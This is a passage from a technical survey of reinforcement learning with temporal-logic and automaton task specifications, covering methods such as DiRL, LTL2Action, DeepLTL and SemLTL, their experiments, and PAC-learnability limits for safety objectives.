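A region usually contains many states, and a policy that works well from one of them may fail from another. Suppose key A lies in a room, and the policy from there to the door succeeds every time from the east half and 60% of the time from the west half. Tested from random positions in the room, it succeeds 80% of the time. But if the previous policy always stops in the west half, the policy to the door succeeds only 60% of the time. The route via A then succeeds 54% of the time and is worse than the route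 via B.

DiRL avoids this error by running the policies for the route so far, collecting the states in which they end, and training and testing the next policy from those states. The costs then depend on the route, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed costs. The most reliable way into a room may leave the robot in a corner from which the next step is hard, and because DiRL keeps only one route to each vertex, it can miss a better overall route. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore call the search a heuristic, but they prove that the chosen route satisfies the task with a probability of at least e^(−cost), here 0.72. The true probability may be higher because the agent may also complete the task in some unplanned way. DiRL estimates the costs from sample runs, so the bound is only as accurate as those estimates.

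DiRL also fixes one route in advance, so an agent that slips on the way to A and lands next to B still heads for A. The training program must also be able to restart the environment from any state the agent has already visited. This is easy in most simulators but not on a real robot, which would have to repeat the earlier parts of the task to reach such a state.

In one set of experiments, an agent moved in continuous space through a building with 16 rooms and had five tasks of increasing length. In each stretch of a task, it could go through either of two intermediate rooms. Over ten runs, DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, and the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. None of the baselines did well on tasks beyond the second. The baselines included the original SPECTRL and the reward-machine methods QRM and HRM, from 2018 and 2020, with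 and without counterfactual experience. DiRL also did far better than the baselines in three tasks where a simulated robot arm moved a block, with five runs each. Some of its advantage may come from restarting in the middle of a task, which the reward-machine methods don't normally do.

DiRL still trains its policies for a single task. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest extending the language with conditions ("do this only if it is raining") and repetition ("repeat this until the tank is full").

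### Reusing policies for a new formula

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues published a method that learns several temporal-logic tasks at once. It uses progression to find all the formulas that the tasks can turn into, and learns a policy for each from the same experience. An agent trained this way on the running task also learns a policy for F door ∧ G ¬lava, the formula that remains once it has the key. But the method covers only formulas that arise from the training tasks. Later methods learn more general policies and plan how to combine them when given a new formula.

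#### The Logical Options Framework

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) learns one option, or sub-policy, for each subgoal. It divides the formula into what the agent must achieve and what it must avoid, and distinguishes three kinds of proposition. In the paper's example, a parent has to go shopping, pick up a child and go home without driving into a lake, but can skip the pickup if the other parent phones to say they will do it. The shop, the child and home are subgoals, the lake is a safety proposition, and the phone call is an event the agent can't control.

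Each option learns to reach its subgoal from anywhere, with a penalty for violating a safety proposition. The program then stores each option's expected total reward and where it ends, for every starting state, so it can plan over pairs of environment state and automaton state without further experience. In the corridor, with a penalty of 1 per move, the program can compare "key, then door", which has a total penalty of 2 + 4 = 6, with a detour to the door first, which has a total of 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. For the reverse task, F(door ∧ F key), it uses the same two options with a different automaton. Araki and colleagues report that a new task takes 10 to 50 rounds of such planning.

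They prove that the plan is the best possible combination of the options and, under certain conditions, that no other policy does better. Several assumptions matter here:

- Each subgoal is true in exactly one state. All routes to the key then end in the same place, so the fastest way there can't spoil what follows.
- Every option always reaches its subgoal. This holds if each step has a finite cost and only arrival ends the episode, because never arriving would then cost infinitely much. The argument requires a discount factor of 1, which the experiments use. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1 per step, standing still forever costs only 10, so an agent might prefer that to a route with a penalty of 20.
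- The agent can still finish from every automaton state by visiting subgoals. The basic version therefore excludes tasks such as ¬door U key, where an early visit to the door is fatal, although an extension allows subgoals in safety requirements.
- The agent can observe the events.

The experiments covered a delivery task in a grid, a simulated two-dimensional arm and a three-dimensional pick-and-place task. The agent can reuse its options for new goals, but not always under new prohibitions. For example, if a new formula forbids water and the option for the key goes through water, the agent has to learn a new option.

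#### LTL-Transfer

The method in *LTL-Transfer* (2022) stores each option with a pair of conditions, one for staying in an automaton state and one for leaving it, as in "no lava until the key". Given a new formula, the program builds its automaton, finds all paths to an accepting state and looks for stored options whose conditions match the first edge of any path. It runs the matching option with the highest score for completing its edge from the current state. If the automaton doesn't change state, the program tries the next option, and it reports failure when none is left.

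Once trained on the running task, an agent can attempt F(door ∧ F key) ∧ G ¬lava without further training, because it already has an option for reaching the door without touching lava. For F key ∧ G ¬water, it may have no matching option, in which case it stops rather than risk touching water. The rule for choosing an option compares only first edges, so it doesn't guarantee the most reliable or the shortest route. With the success rates above, the agent would choose key B because 0.95 is higher than 0.9, although the whole route through key B succeeds less often.

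#### Skill Machines

*Skill Machines* (2022) also combines policies within a single step of the task. The agent learns *skill primitives*, one for each basic proposition or constraint. Each primitive stores how good every action is for each goal the agent might end up at, and the agent combines these values with Boolean operators. For "a blue key", it takes the lower of the values for "blue" and "key" at each goal, and for "blue or key" it takes the higher. Three propositions allow 8 labels and 2⁸ = 256 sets of labels to aim for, but the agent learns only three primitives.

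A *skill machine* is an automaton that assigns such a Boolean combination to each of its states. According to the paper, agents can then solve new temporal tasks with little or no further learning. This does not guarantee optimal behavior, because a skill that is ideal for one state of the machine can leave the agent badly placed for the next.

| | Logical Options Framework | LTL-Transfer | Skill Machines |
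|---|---|---|---|
| Learned once | one option per subgoal | one option per pair of "stay" and "leave" conditions | one primitive per proposition or constraint |
| Computed for a new formula | a plan over automaton and environment states | matches between stored options and automaton edges | a Boolean combination of primitives for each machine state |
| Quality of the result | best combination of options, and optimal overall under the conditions above | no guarantee of the best route | solves new tasks with little or no further learning |

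### The best next step can spoil the whole task

The main objection to these methods, which also applies to HRM, is that each subgoal's policy is learned without regard to later subgoals. For example, a grid might have two copies of the key, 2 and 4 steps from the agent, with the door 9 steps from the nearer copy and 3 steps from the other. A policy that fetches a key as fast as possible goes to the nearer one, so the whole task takes 11 steps instead of 7. If episodes end after 10 steps, the agent fails every time, even though each of its policies is optimal for its own subgoal.

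Yalcinkaya and colleagues illustrate this objection with a small grid that has two orange squares and a green one. The task is to visit orange and then green, and the nearer orange square leads away from the green one. They argue that any method that plans over an automaton and trains policies for the subgoals will choose the wrong orange square, because it can't distinguish between the two. Their own agent, which receives the whole automaton as an input, quickly learned the shorter route.

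The argument doesn't apply to every such method. If the two keys have separate names, the task becomes F((key1 ∨ key2) ∧ F door), and a planner can compare the routes. The Logical Options Framework requires separate names, since each subgoal may be true in only one state, and it would find the 7-step route. DiRL could also treat the keys as separate vertices, but it compares routes by success rate, not length. If all four policies always succeed, both routes have a cost of 0, so DiRL doesn't favor the shorter one unless a time limit makes the longer one fail.

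If each target has ten copies and every copy has its own name, there are 100 edges between one target and the next, and someone has to tell the copies apart on every new map. Even a single target can cause the problem if its region is large, because a robot can enter a room on the wrong side for its next target. DiRL adapts each policy to the one before it, but not to the one after it.

*Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) keeps the graph of reach-avoid tasks but makes the policy for each edge depend on the sub-tasks that follow. If either of two keys will do, the agent can fetch one when it must go to the door next and the other when it must go to the window. Such a policy is harder to learn because it must cover many combinations of current and future sub-tasks. An agent that conditions on the whole automaton, like that of Yalcinkaya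 and colleagues, is the extreme case of this approach.

### Curricula built from the automaton

The automaton can also determine which tasks an agent practises, while the agent still ends up with a single policy. *Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) uses it to generate a *curriculum*, a series of easier tasks that leads up to the full task. The agent trains on the full task last, so it can still correct habits that helped only with an early part.

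Their method, AGCL, needs an LTLf formula and a description of the objects in the environment with a range for each quantity, such as a grid 6 to 12 cells wide with up to four trees. It works as follows:

1. Translate the formula into a DFA and list the paths to acceptance that contain no cycle.
2. For each DFA state on a path, list smaller environments in which the agent can reach that state. A state that requires a tree needs an environment with at least one tree.
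3. Combine these into candidate curricula and choose one by its average *jump score*, a measure of how much harder each task is than the one before.
4. Train on the tasks in order, starting each time from the neural network that the previous task produced.

A second version builds a graph instead of a sequence. For F tree ∧ F rock, one agent learns to collect a tree while another learns to collect a rock. Learning on the final task then starts from a weighted average of what they learned.

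The average jump score can't distinguish a steady curriculum from an uneven one. The score from one task to the next is the increase in average similarity to the final task, in starting set-up and goal. The average score therefore depends only on the first task, the last task and the number of tasks. For example, a curriculum with similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 has jumps of 0.4 and 0.4, while one with 0.2, 0.9 and 1 has jumps of 0.7 and 0.1, but both average 0.4.

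AGCL nevertheless worked well. In the main experiment, an agent in a grid had to collect two trees and a rock before making a pogo stick at a crafting table, a task that takes about 100 million steps to learn from scratch. Over ten trials, both versions learned faster than reward shaping, QRM and two general curriculum methods, even counting the steps spent on the easier tasks. The graph version was fastest. The ranking was similar when the environment contained irrelevant objects, when the object description was inaccurate, and in two robot simulations. When the program selected from only a quarter of the candidate curricula, learning took longer but was still faster than with the other methods. The choice of curriculum therefore matters somewhat, but most of the benefit may come from having any reasonable curriculum.

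The method works only if someone can build the smaller environments, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the DFA. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead starts from SPECTRL's graph and explicitly aims to minimise the total number of steps the agent spends exploring and learning the sub-tasks.

### Formulas on a slower clock

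Separately learned policies take different numbers of steps, which makes the next operator, X, awkward to use. X refers to the next step of the trace, so F(key ∧ X door) requires the robot to be at the door one step after it is at the key. The robot needs several steps to get there, and a designer might have meant only that the door is the next place it visits. De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi solve this in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* with a second automaton, the *clock*. The clock reads every label and ticks at some of them, and the task automaton reads only those labels.

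If the clock ticks exactly when the label isn't empty, the task automaton receives the trace {key}, ∅, ∅, {door} as {key}, {door}, which satisfies F(key ∧ X door). Without a clock, the designer would have to write something like F(key ∧ X((¬key ∧ ¬lava) U door)).

A program can combine the two automata into one reward machine whose states are pairs of a clock state and a task state. The clock moves on every label, but the task automaton moves, and the machine gives its reward, only when the clock ticks. The number of states is at most the product of the two sizes. A clock that ticks on every tenth step needs ten states, so combining it with the running task's four states gives at most 40. Any method for reward machines then works without modification.

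Such a clock needs LDLf, because LTLf can't count in this way. If LTLf can express both the clock and the task, it can also express their combination. But the translation De Giacomo and colleagues describe can involve four exponential increases in size, so they recommend combining the automata directly.

Their example shows how easily a translation by hand goes wrong. The task is X p, and the clock ticks whenever q is true, so the agent should receive a reward at every tick from the second onwards if p was true at the second. They give ¬q U (q ∧ X(¬q U (p ∧ q))) as the equivalent formula without a clock. Once this formula becomes true, it stays true, so the agent also receives rewards between ticks. Adding the conjunct F(q ∧ ¬X true), which requires q to be true at the latest step, fixes this.

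The paper contains no experiments. Its claim that the agent doesn't need to see the labels is based on the proof for restraining bolts, which is missing an assumption, so the claim needs that assumption too.

A slow clock can also miss violations of safety requirements. If the automaton for G ¬lava reads only every tenth label, the agent can walk through lava on the nine steps between readings without penalty. A designer can keep the slow clock for F(key ∧ F door) and give G ¬lava its own automaton, which reads every label.

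## From 2021: one policy for formulas it was not trained on

A policy for a single task can receive the automaton's state as a number, because state 2 always means the same thing, such as "key held". In another task's automaton, state 2 may mean something unrelated, so a policy for many tasks needs a description of the task itself as an input, alongside the environment state. Each training episode uses a random task, and the policy has to learn how its actions should depend on the description. If this works, the agent can carry out a new task without further learning, which researchers call *zero-shot* generalisation.

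The description has to change during the episode. If an agent in the corridor always received F(key ∧ F door), it would again have no record in cell 2 of whether it has the key. If the program instead supplies the remaining task, the agent receives the equivalent of F door once it has the key. Supplying the remaining task also lets the agent reuse experience. F(key ∧ F door) and F(window ∧ F door) both leave F door after their first part, so practising one task helps with the other.

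### LTL2Action: the formula as an input

Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 with LTL2Action. It updates the formula by progression after every step and feeds the result to a graph neural network, which treats the formula as a tree. In F(key ∧ F door), the first F is at the top, "and" is below it, and key and the second F are below that. The network gives each node a list of numbers for its symbol, then repeatedly combines each node's list with those of its neighbours. This produces an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the whole task. The policy receives the embedding together with its observation of the environment.

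As Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, the agent earns a reward of 1 when the formula progresses to *true*. The running formula never does, because G ¬lava remains after the agent opens the door. A designer would have to write

¬lava U (key ∧ (¬lava U (door ∧ ¬lava)))

which forbids lava only until the agent has opened the door.

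At first, the agent can neither interpret the task nor find its way around. LTL2Action separates the two problems by pretraining the graph network in an environment without dynamics, where the agent picks a proposition at each step and that proposition becomes the next label. For F(key ∧ F door), it only has to learn to pick key and then door. The agent then uses the pretrained network in the real environment, where it has to learn how to reach the key and the door. Vaezipoor and colleagues found that pretraining on a given class of tasks helped the agent learn that class.

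They also provided two environments that later papers kept using. *Letterworld* is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random cells. In *Zones*, a simulated robot steers and accelerates across a plane with randomly placed coloured circles, which it senses with lidar, a sensor that measures distances. The propositions are the letters in *Letterworld* and the colours in *Zones*.

### Automata as an input

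Two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. For example, F door and F door ∨ F(key ∧ F door) are equivalent, and a network that reads formulas has to learn that they are. The smallest DFA is the same for both. DFAs can also express tasks that LTLf can't, such as toggling an even number of times. In 2024, Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore gave the agent automata instead of formulas.

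A task in their method is a set of DFAs that must all accept. Keeping them separate saves a lot of space, because their sizes add up, whereas in a single DFA for the conjunction they can multiply. The program turns the set into a graph:

1. Every automaton state becomes a node, marked as initial, accepting or rejecting where applicable.
2. Every transition between different states also becomes a node, which records the labels that trigger it.
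3. The edges point backwards, so that information about later parts of the task flows towards the initial state.
4. An extra "AND" node collects information from the initial states of all the DFAs.

After eight rounds of exchange between neighbours, the AND node holds the task's embedding, a list of 32 numbers. After the agent moves, the program updates each DFA's current state, makes it the new initial state and minimises the DFA.

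The number of rounds limits how far ahead the policy can plan. Information takes two rounds to cross one transition, because each transition has its own node, and one more to reach the AND node. Eight rounds therefore cover about four transitions. In a task with ten targets in a row, the agent chooses its route to the first without information about the last six. It can still complete the task, because it receives information about later targets as it makes progress, but its route may be longer than necessary.

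### Training on mutated automata

There are infinitely many DFAs and no neutral way to draw one at random. Yalcinkaya and colleagues start from sequences of reach-avoid tasks and generate *reach-avoid derived* (RAD) automata in four steps:

1. Draw a random length and build a chain of states. In each state, one random symbol leads to the next state and another leads to a rejecting sink.
2. Each remaining symbol usually leaves the state unchanged, but with probability 0.1 it also leads forwards or to the sink.
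3. Mutate the chain by redirecting a random transition to a random state. Remove any transitions out of the accepting state, and minimise.
4. Repeat the third step several times, discarding mutations that make the task trivial.

In a chain for "key, then door, without lava", for example, a mutation might add a transition from the sink back to "no key" on the label {water}, so that the agent can recover from entering lava by visiting water. Another mutation might send "key held" back to "no key" on {window}, so that the agent loses the key if it visits the window.

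Each training task had up to five DFAs with up to ten states each, but the sampling rule gave about three quarters of the tasks only one or two DFAs. Yalcinkaya and colleagues pretrained the graph network for 10 million steps without dynamics, as in LTL2Action. They then froze it, so training in the real environment changed only the rest of the policy.

In Letterworld, the agent with the frozen network satisfied over 95% of randomly drawn RAD tasks. It averaged about five steps per task, so most of these tasks were probably short. Without pretraining, the agent barely learned anything in either environment. Freezing the network made training about 20% faster. Freezing mattered most with an older type of graph network, which did much worse when its weights could change.

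### Longer and different tasks

The pretrained network also worked on larger tasks than those it was trained on. In the environment without dynamics, it solved nearly all conjunctions of up to ten one-step reach-avoid tasks, and nearly 90% of conjunctions of up to five tasks with up to five steps each. In Letterworld, the policy satisfied some classes of ten-step tasks more than 90% of the time. Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained another policy only on conjunctions of one-step tasks, using a frozen graph network that had been pretrained on tasks with several stages. This policy still satisfied 90% of RAD tasks.

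They also tested *parity* tasks, where the same symbol takes the automaton into a bad state and back out. If the symbol is lava and the goal is the door, the agent must have touched lava an even number of times when it reaches the door. LTLf can't express this condition. The agents did well, but parity tasks are among the easier ones because no mistake is permanent. The random mutations can also produce this pattern, so the agents may have seen it in training.

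Results in Zones were weaker. The robot could handle conjunctions of up to ten DFAs if each was short, but it did much worse when a single DFA required five or more steps. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suspect that it ran out of time, because steering a robot takes longer than moving between cells.

They compared their agent with LTL2Action in Letterworld on two classes of LTLf tasks, visits in partly fixed orders and reach-avoid sequences. Each LTL2Action agent had trained on one of the classes, and the RAD agent on neither. On the basic ordering tasks, the RAD agent and the LTL2Action agents trained on that class all achieved 100%. On the basic reach-avoid tasks, the RAD agent did better than the LTL2Action agents trained on them. However, the LTL2Action agents used the older type of graph network, which generally did worse in this paper, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the RAD agent's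 advantage comes from using automata.

### When different tasks get different embeddings

If an encoder gives two different tasks the same embedding, the policy has to treat them alike, however long it is trained. To avoid this, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder to give two DFAs the same embedding exactly when they are *bisimilar*. Two DFAs are bisimilar if, after any sequence of labels, either both have accepted, both have permanently failed, or neither has finished.

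The training uses a distance between DFAs. Let r(A, l) be 1 if the label l takes DFA A to acceptance, −1 if it takes A to permanent failure, and 0 otherwise. The distance satisfies

d(A, B) = max over l of [ |r(A, l) − r(B, l)| + γ d(A′, B′) ]

where A′ and B′ are what remains of the two DFAs after l. For F door and F(key ∧ F door), the label {door} completes the first task but not the second, so the distance is at least 1. If no sequence of labels ever produces different rewards, the distance is 0 and the tasks are the same. A helper policy learns to pick labels that tell two DFAs apart, while the encoder learns to place their embeddings at the right distance.

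According to the main theorem, a policy that receives these embeddings can do as well as one that receives the DFAs themselves. It assumes that:

- every DFA stops changing once it accepts, which excludes G ¬lava and the original running task
- the DFAs have at most a fixed number of states
- the encoder is large enough to give every task its own embedding
- training finds the exact optimum, which the algorithm used here does not guarantee

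The proof also requires the distances between embeddings to match d exactly, which is impossible under the published definitions. A DFA that has accepted gives a reward of 1 on every further label and one that has failed gives −1, so the distance between them is 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, or 20 for γ = 0.9. But the method scales all embeddings to length 1 before measuring distances, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The encoder may still separate all tasks, since this only requires different tasks to have different embeddings, but the proof does not establish that it does.

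In the experiments, the encoder was trained on DFAs with up to 10 states. The test sample included some with 11 to 20 states, and the embeddings of any two different DFAs in it differed by more than 10⁻⁸. This test is lenient, because a policy could hardly use a difference that small. More usefully, policies for reach-avoid tasks with three to six states learned better with the new embeddings than with those from 2024.

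The same paper proves that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for all the DFAs while making a number of mistakes polynomial in the product of the number of environment states and the number of DFAs. There are more than 10⁹⁰ DFAs with ten states over the 12 letters of Letterworld, so this bound is too large to be useful. Any success in practice has to come from similarities between tasks, which the theorem does not take into account.

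### Several agents with a task each

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to teams. Each agent has its own DFA, and the team succeeds only if all the DFAs accept. The agents move in a grid with numbered tokens and locked rooms. A door stays open only while an agent stands in the doorway or on a button of the same colour, so an agent may have to interrupt its own task to let another through. Each policy therefore receives the embeddings of all the agents' remaining tasks. The agents can't send each other messages.

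A reward for team success alone was too rare to learn from, so the method adds potential-based shaping. An agent's potential is 1 if its own DFA has accepted and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, no team learned well without the shaping. As defined, the potential does not return to zero when time runs out, so the shaping may reward selfish behaviour.

These are the success rates in one of the two layouts for each team size, after training on RAD automata with up to five states:

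| Team and test tasks | Pretrained embeddings | Embeddings learned during training |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, RAD tasks with up to 5 states | 82% | 86% |
| Two agents, ordered visits with up to 10 states | 68% | 78% |
| Four agents, RAD tasks with up to 5 states | 74% | 57% |
| Four agents, ordered visits with up to 10 states | 48% | 35% |

Pretraining helped the larger teams but not the smaller ones. With four agents and reach-avoid tasks of up to ten states, even the pretrained version succeeded only 28% of the time. All four agents have to finish for the team to succeed. If each agent had an independent 73% chance of finishing, the team would succeed 28% of the time.

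Each trained agent also estimates how well it will do on a given task, and the team can use these estimates to assign tasks. In a layout where four agents start in different rooms, assigning tasks this way raised success on reach-avoid tasks from 76% to 83%. The method compares every possible assignment, which is easy for four agents (24 assignments) but not for ten (about 3.6 million).

Some of the learned behaviour is clearly cooperative. In one episode, two agents entered a room together, each holding the door for the other. In another, an agent without a task of its own stood on a button so that its partner could reach one token in the next room instead of two in its own room.

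### DeepLTL: choosing among sequences

An encoder for whole automata has to learn which of several ways to complete a task is best. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses a search to make that choice. It works with Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For a task with a definite end, such as F(key ∧ F door), the automaton stays in the accepting state once it reaches it.

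A *reach-avoid sequence* lists the reach-avoid tasks along one path through the automaton, each as a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. The running task without {key, door} gives "reach {key} and avoid lava, then reach {door} and avoid lava", followed by "keep avoiding lava". DeepLTL uses these sequences as follows:

1. In training, the agent receives random reach-avoid sequences, starting with single targets and moving to longer ones as it improves. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for a label it should have avoided.
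2. It also learns to estimate the value of any sequence from any environment state.
3. Given a new formula, the program builds the automaton and lists every path from the current state to acceptance.
4. The agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value, and the program chooses again when the automaton changes state.

Suppose the task is to reach either green or yellow without touching blue, and a blue circle lies in front of the green one. The estimate for "reach green, avoid blue" is then lower than the one for yellow, so the agent heads for yellow. Unlike the planners that chain separate policies, DeepLTL gives its policy the whole remaining sequence, so the agent's route to the first target can depend on the second.

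Avoiding every label that leaves the path can be too strict, as with {key, door} in the running task. DeepLTL therefore marks a label as one for the agent to avoid only if it would lower the estimated value by at least 0.4.

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that plans over the automaton and learns a separate policy for each proposition. Besides Letterworld and Zones, they used *FlatWorld*, a plane with overlapping coloured regions. Each agent trained for 15 million steps. The table gives the range of success rates over the test formulas with finite solutions:

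| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letterworld | 5 | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| Zones | 6 | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL had the highest or joint highest success rate on all 16 formulas, and it needed the fewest steps on each of the 11 formulas in Letterworld and Zones. It also reached twelve targets in a fixed order 98% of the time, although its training sequences had at most three elements.

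LTL2Action scored low partly because it was trained on randomly drawn reach-avoid formulas, while many of the test formulas had other shapes. Jackermeier and Abate tried training it on more complex formulas, but it performed worse. DeepLTL has an advantage because every new formula breaks down into sequences of the kind it was trained on.

Some of the test formulas are also easier than they look. One in Letterworld is

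((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) → F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i)

Under this formula, any visit to a, b, c or d before the agent reaches h commits it to visiting e, f and g in that order. The agent can skip e, f and g by avoiding a, b, c and d and going to h and then to i. DeepLTL needed 9.5 steps on average, compared with 25.6 for GCRL-LTL, which suggests that DeepLTL usually found this shortcut.

### Automaton states with formulas as labels

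DeepLTL has to list every path before it can act, and a task to visit ten places in any order has about 3.6 million paths. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues avoid the list with *SemLTL*. Its translation labels each automaton state with the formula still to satisfy. The program builds a state only when the agent reaches it, and computes the policy's input from the state's label. For tasks with a definite end, the label is the progressed formula, as in LTL2Action. Tasks that go on forever need a second formula to record recurring goals.

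SemLTL does not use a graph network to read the formula. It computes two kinds of number instead. The first is based on *trueness*, a rough measure of how close a formula is to being satisfied. The program replaces each outermost temporal subformula with a Boolean variable and calculates the share of assignments that make the result true. The running task becomes x ∧ y, which is true for one of four assignments, so its trueness is 0.25. For each proposition, the policy receives the change in trueness that seeing it would cause:

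| Next label | Formula afterwards | Trueness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| {key} | (F door ∨ F(key ∧ F door)) ∧ G ¬lava | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| {door} | F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava | 0.25 | 0 |
| {lava} | false | 0 | −0.25 |

The last column gives the agent enough information to look for the key and stay off the lava, but only because progression leaves a redundant subformula behind. If the program simplified the first formula to F door ∧ G ¬lava, its trueness would be 0.25, and fetching the key would no longer count as progress.

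The second kind of number indicates what will matter afterwards. For each pair of propositions p and q, the program progresses the formula by {p} and lists sets of propositions that would satisfy the remaining task if they held forever. It then calculates the share of these sets that contain q. In the running task, every set listed after progressing by {key} contains door, so these numbers indicate that the door comes next while the agent is still choosing a key.

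Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues tested this in a grid with two rooms that each contain a parcel. One room also contains a hammer and the other a wrench, and the agent can't leave a room after entering it. The task is to fetch a parcel and then a specified tool. The agent picked the right room half the time without the second kind of number, and learned to choose correctly with it.

That test has only two stages, and the method can fail with three. The tasks F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) and F(a ∧ F(c ∧ F b)) produce the same numbers of both kinds, because b and c are equally necessary after a and the numbers do not record their order. If one copy of a is near b and another is near c, the agent can't tell which copy of a to visit. The 2025 automaton embeddings were meant to solve this problem. SemLTL can still complete both tasks, because the agent can tell the order of b and c once it has reached a.

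The experiments used Letterworld and a harder version of Zones with eight colours. "None" means that the program failed to produce even one action within ten minutes:

| Environment and tasks | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letterworld, formulas from earlier papers | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Letterworld, 3 alternative sequences of 3 steps | 233 | 57% | none | 99% |
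| Letterworld, 6 alternative sequences of 4 steps | 1,072 | 12% | none | 91% |
| Letterworld, a goal with 8 "respond" rules | 300 | 74% | none | 100% |
| Zones, formulas from earlier papers | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| Zones, 3 alternative sequences of 3 steps | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% |
| Zones, 8 alternative sequences of 4 steps | 1,162 | 39% | none | 79% |

DeepLTL did as well as SemLTL or slightly better where it could run, but SemLTL still works when the automaton is large. SemLTL also did far better than LTL2Action, although both receive the same progressed formula on these tasks, so how a method encodes the formula matters a great deal.

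The agent's task can be simple even when the automaton is large. With the eight "respond" rules, SemLTL built only 2.8 of the 300 states on average. As in the earlier formula with nine letters, the agent could avoid everything that triggers a rule and go straight to the goal. When a formula offers six alternative sequences, the agent needs to complete only one.

### What "zero-shot" has covered

In all of these experiments, zero-shot generalisation meant recombining familiar goals and prohibitions, because the agents had practised with every proposition in the new formulas. A Letterworld agent can receive an unfamiliar formula about its 12 letters, but its input has no place for a thirteenth, and it would never have learned to find that letter. The maps were new in each episode but always of the same kind, and the agent's movements worked as they had in training.

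Within those limits, the evidence is good. DeepLTL and SemLTL handled formulas with shapes absent from their training, and the automaton embeddings worked for twice as many conjoined tasks. But success rates fell when navigation was harder, as in Zones, or when several agents had to finish. A single robot failed in about one episode in five on a formula with over a thousand automaton states, though a 79% success rate may be impressive for a formula that large.

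All the environments were simulated, and software supplied correct labels. On a real robot, the agent would also have to recognise the key, the door and the lava. Yalcinkaya and colleagues list the need for a given labelling function as a limitation in 2024 and again in 2026. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues leave robots with unknown labelling functions to future work.

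## From 2021: what can be guaranteed, and what satisfying a formula shows

The success rates reported so far come from experiments on particular kinds of maps. A designer might prefer a guarantee that, after a number of training steps known in advance, the agent will satisfy the formula almost as often as any agent could. Without further knowledge of the environment, this guarantee is possible only for tasks with a known time limit.

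### A difference too small to measure

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, gave an early warning that a small change in transition probabilities can greatly change the probability of satisfying a formula. In a version of their example, an agent with the task G ¬lava chooses between two platforms above lava and stays on its choice forever. Platform A always holds, while platform B holds with probability 0.9999 at each step and otherwise drops the agent into the lava. The agent satisfies the formula with probability 1 on A but with probability 0 on B, where it eventually falls.

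But B holds for 1,000 steps in a row about 90% of the time, so the agent can easily mistake it for a platform that always holds. A longer test would show that B can fail, but it probably wouldn't show this for a platform that holds with probability 0.9999999. No finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of 1 from every probability just below it.

Discounted return is less sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities. An agent with sufficiently accurate estimates can compute a policy that is nearly optimal in the real environment, a result known as the simulation lemma. With a reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.99, staying on A is worth 100 and staying on B is worth 99. An agent that chooses B therefore loses only 1% of its return, even though it has no chance of satisfying G ¬lava.

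### Why no number of samples is always enough

A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee allows a small error and a small chance of failure. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses a version for MDPs called PAC-MDP. The learning algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and a policy is ε-optimal if its probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − p, at most N of these policies are not ε-optimal. N may depend on ε, p, the length of the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

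Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, and N is polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/p. Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety requirements. In platform terms, the agent in their construction starts on A and can step over to B at any time, but can't come back. There are two possible worlds:

- In world 1, A always holds, and B drops the agent with probability δ per step.
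- In world 2, B always holds, and A drops the agent with probability δ per step.

The proof has four steps:

1. For ε below 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both worlds. In world 1, an ε-optimal policy must stay on A forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In world 2, the same policy falls from A with probability at least 1 − ε, although stepping over to B immediately would have been perfectly safe.
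2. Suppose an algorithm had a bound N for p = 0.1, and look at its first 2N + 1 policies. In each world, with probability at least 0.9, at least N + 1 of them are ε-optimal.
3. Now choose δ so small that, with probability at least 0.9, neither platform gives way during these 2N + 1 steps. If N is a million, δ = 0.00000005 is small enough.
4. As long as both platforms hold, the algorithm receives the same data in both worlds and can't adapt its policies to either. With probability at least 0.8, at least N + 1 of them must be ε-optimal in world 1, and with probability at least 0.8, at least N + 1 must be ε-optimal in world 2. By step 1, these two events can't happen together, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.6.

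A larger N doesn't help, because δ can always be smaller. Alur and colleagues note that the proof also works for reaching a goal. For example, an agent might have to commit to waiting at one of two doors, where one opens with probability δ per step and the other never opens.

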